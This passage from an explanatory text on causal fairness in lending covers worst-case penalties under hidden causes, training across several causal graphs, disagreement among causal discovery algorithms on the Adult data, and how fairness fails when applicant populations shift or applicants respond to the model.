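Chikahara and colleagues extend their penalty on individual unfairness to cases in which hidden causes prevent them from estimating the two approval rates p₀ and p₁. If p₀ lies between l₀ and u₀, and p₁ between l₁ and u₁, they penalise the worst case:

G = u₁(1 − l₀) + (1 − l₁)u₀

The bounds come from earlier work that covers a single mediator with a few possible values. In a simulation with a hidden common cause, the new penalty brought unfairness closer to zero than the original one, and accuracy fell from 96.1% to 95.7%. Only the direct path was blocked, so the experiment does not show how well the bounds work for a blocked mediator. Removing the attribute and retraining eliminated the direct effect exactly, with an accuracy of 94.0%, so the bounds kept accuracy 1.7 points higher but left some unfairness. Like the original, the new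 penalty tends to favour approving everyone or no one.

If a bank is unsure about the graph's arrows, it can train its model to be approximately fair under several graphs at once. In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) add fairness constraints from competing causal models to the training problem, solve it with gradient-based methods, and demonstrate the approach on two real problems. The constraints are approximate because exact fairness under every model may leave little information to predict from. *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018) proposes another way to combine the models.

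A bank unsure about the arrow between occupation and savings could penalise the blocked effect under both graphs, which would protect it whichever graph was right. But if occupation influences savings, the bank would give up the 15 points of influence that it could have kept. The method also protects only against errors that the candidate graphs cover. If every candidate graph omits the bank branch where customers joined, they will all give a mediated effect of zero.

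### Graphs learned from data

Instead of drawing a graph, a bank could use an algorithm to infer one from data. The PC algorithm tests which variables are independent once others are known. GES searches for the graph that fits best after a penalty for complexity, and FCI allows for hidden common causes. On the Adult data, *Causal Humility* (2026) found that the three algorithms produced substantially different graphs, with different paths from protected attributes to salary. FCI left many of the relevant arrows undecided. So if one of these graphs shows no path from race to salary, that is weak evidence that race has no influence.

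Even a single causal discovery algorithm often returns several graphs that fit the data equally well. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) reports this for PC, GES and a third algorithm on the Adult dataset. It also tests what happens when developers drop features other than the protected attribute, and finds that the results change significantly when a neighbouring graph is used instead.

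*Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring* (2025) gives figures for the combined influence of age, sex and race on salary in the same dataset:

| Method | Direct paths | Indirect paths | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 1 | 32 | 0.386 |
| GES | 2 | 5 | 0.214 |
| Language model judging pairs of variables | 3 | 401 | 0.389 |
| The paper's own method | 1 | Not given | 0.008 |

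The largest total effect is about fifty times the smallest. Disagreement about mediators alone cannot explain this gap, because if nothing in the graph causes an attribute, its total effect is the difference between the groups, regardless of how the arrows among the mediators run. The paper describes its own graph as streamlined, but a small effect is not evidence that a graph is correct. A lender that sees such a table before choosing its algorithm could pick the one that makes its model look fair.

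To stop lenders from changing their causal graph later, Kareem and Çeliktaş propose that they commit to one before using a model and attach a digital fingerprint of it to every decision. Two experts each drew a graph independently, and their agreement was 0.81 (where 1 is perfect) on which arrows to include and 0.74 on which to allow. The graph could still be wrong, because both experts can make the same mistake.

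Results on simulated data are more encouraging. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022), average unfairness was 0.264 for a model that used every feature, 0.203 for one that left out the protected attribute, and 0.079 for the strictest method using a graph learned by GES. Predictions based on the true graph had no unfairness. Replacing the true set of equivalent graphs with the learned one made little difference, though unfairness varied widely between simulations.

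### New populations and applicants who respond

A graph can be correct for the training data and still describe later applicants poorly. The studies on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS do not test this, because they evaluate each model on records from the same dataset it was trained on. Rajamanickam warns that the mortgage results, which come from one state in one year, may not hold elsewhere.

If training makes the score ignore the mediator, the mediated effect stays at zero in any population. But if training only makes opposite effects in different groups cancel, the average effect can change when the mix of groups changes. In the earlier example of part-time work, the effect was −0.20 for younger applicants and +0.20 for older ones, with equal numbers of each. If 70% of later applicants are younger, the average becomes −0.08, even though neither the model nor the influence of sex on working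 hours has changed.

Corrected mediators have a different weakness in that the correction can become outdated. A bank that adds 4,000 to women's savings to offset the effect of sex will overcorrect if that effect later shrinks to 2,000. At 5 points per 1,000 of savings, women would then gain 10 points too many. The bank would have to re-estimate both the effect and the correction.

Applicants may also change their behaviour in response to the model. One solution described earlier removed the mediated effect by giving every woman a score of 0.52, while men scored 0.74 with a stable job and 0.34 without. Men therefore have a reason to find stable jobs before applying, but doing so would not raise a woman's score. If the share of men with stable jobs rose from 70% to 80%, their average score would rise from 0.62 to 0.66, and the parity gap would widen from −0.10 to −0.14. The mediated effect,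 measured with women's scores, would still be zero, so a bank that monitored only the quantity it had penalised would miss the wider gap.
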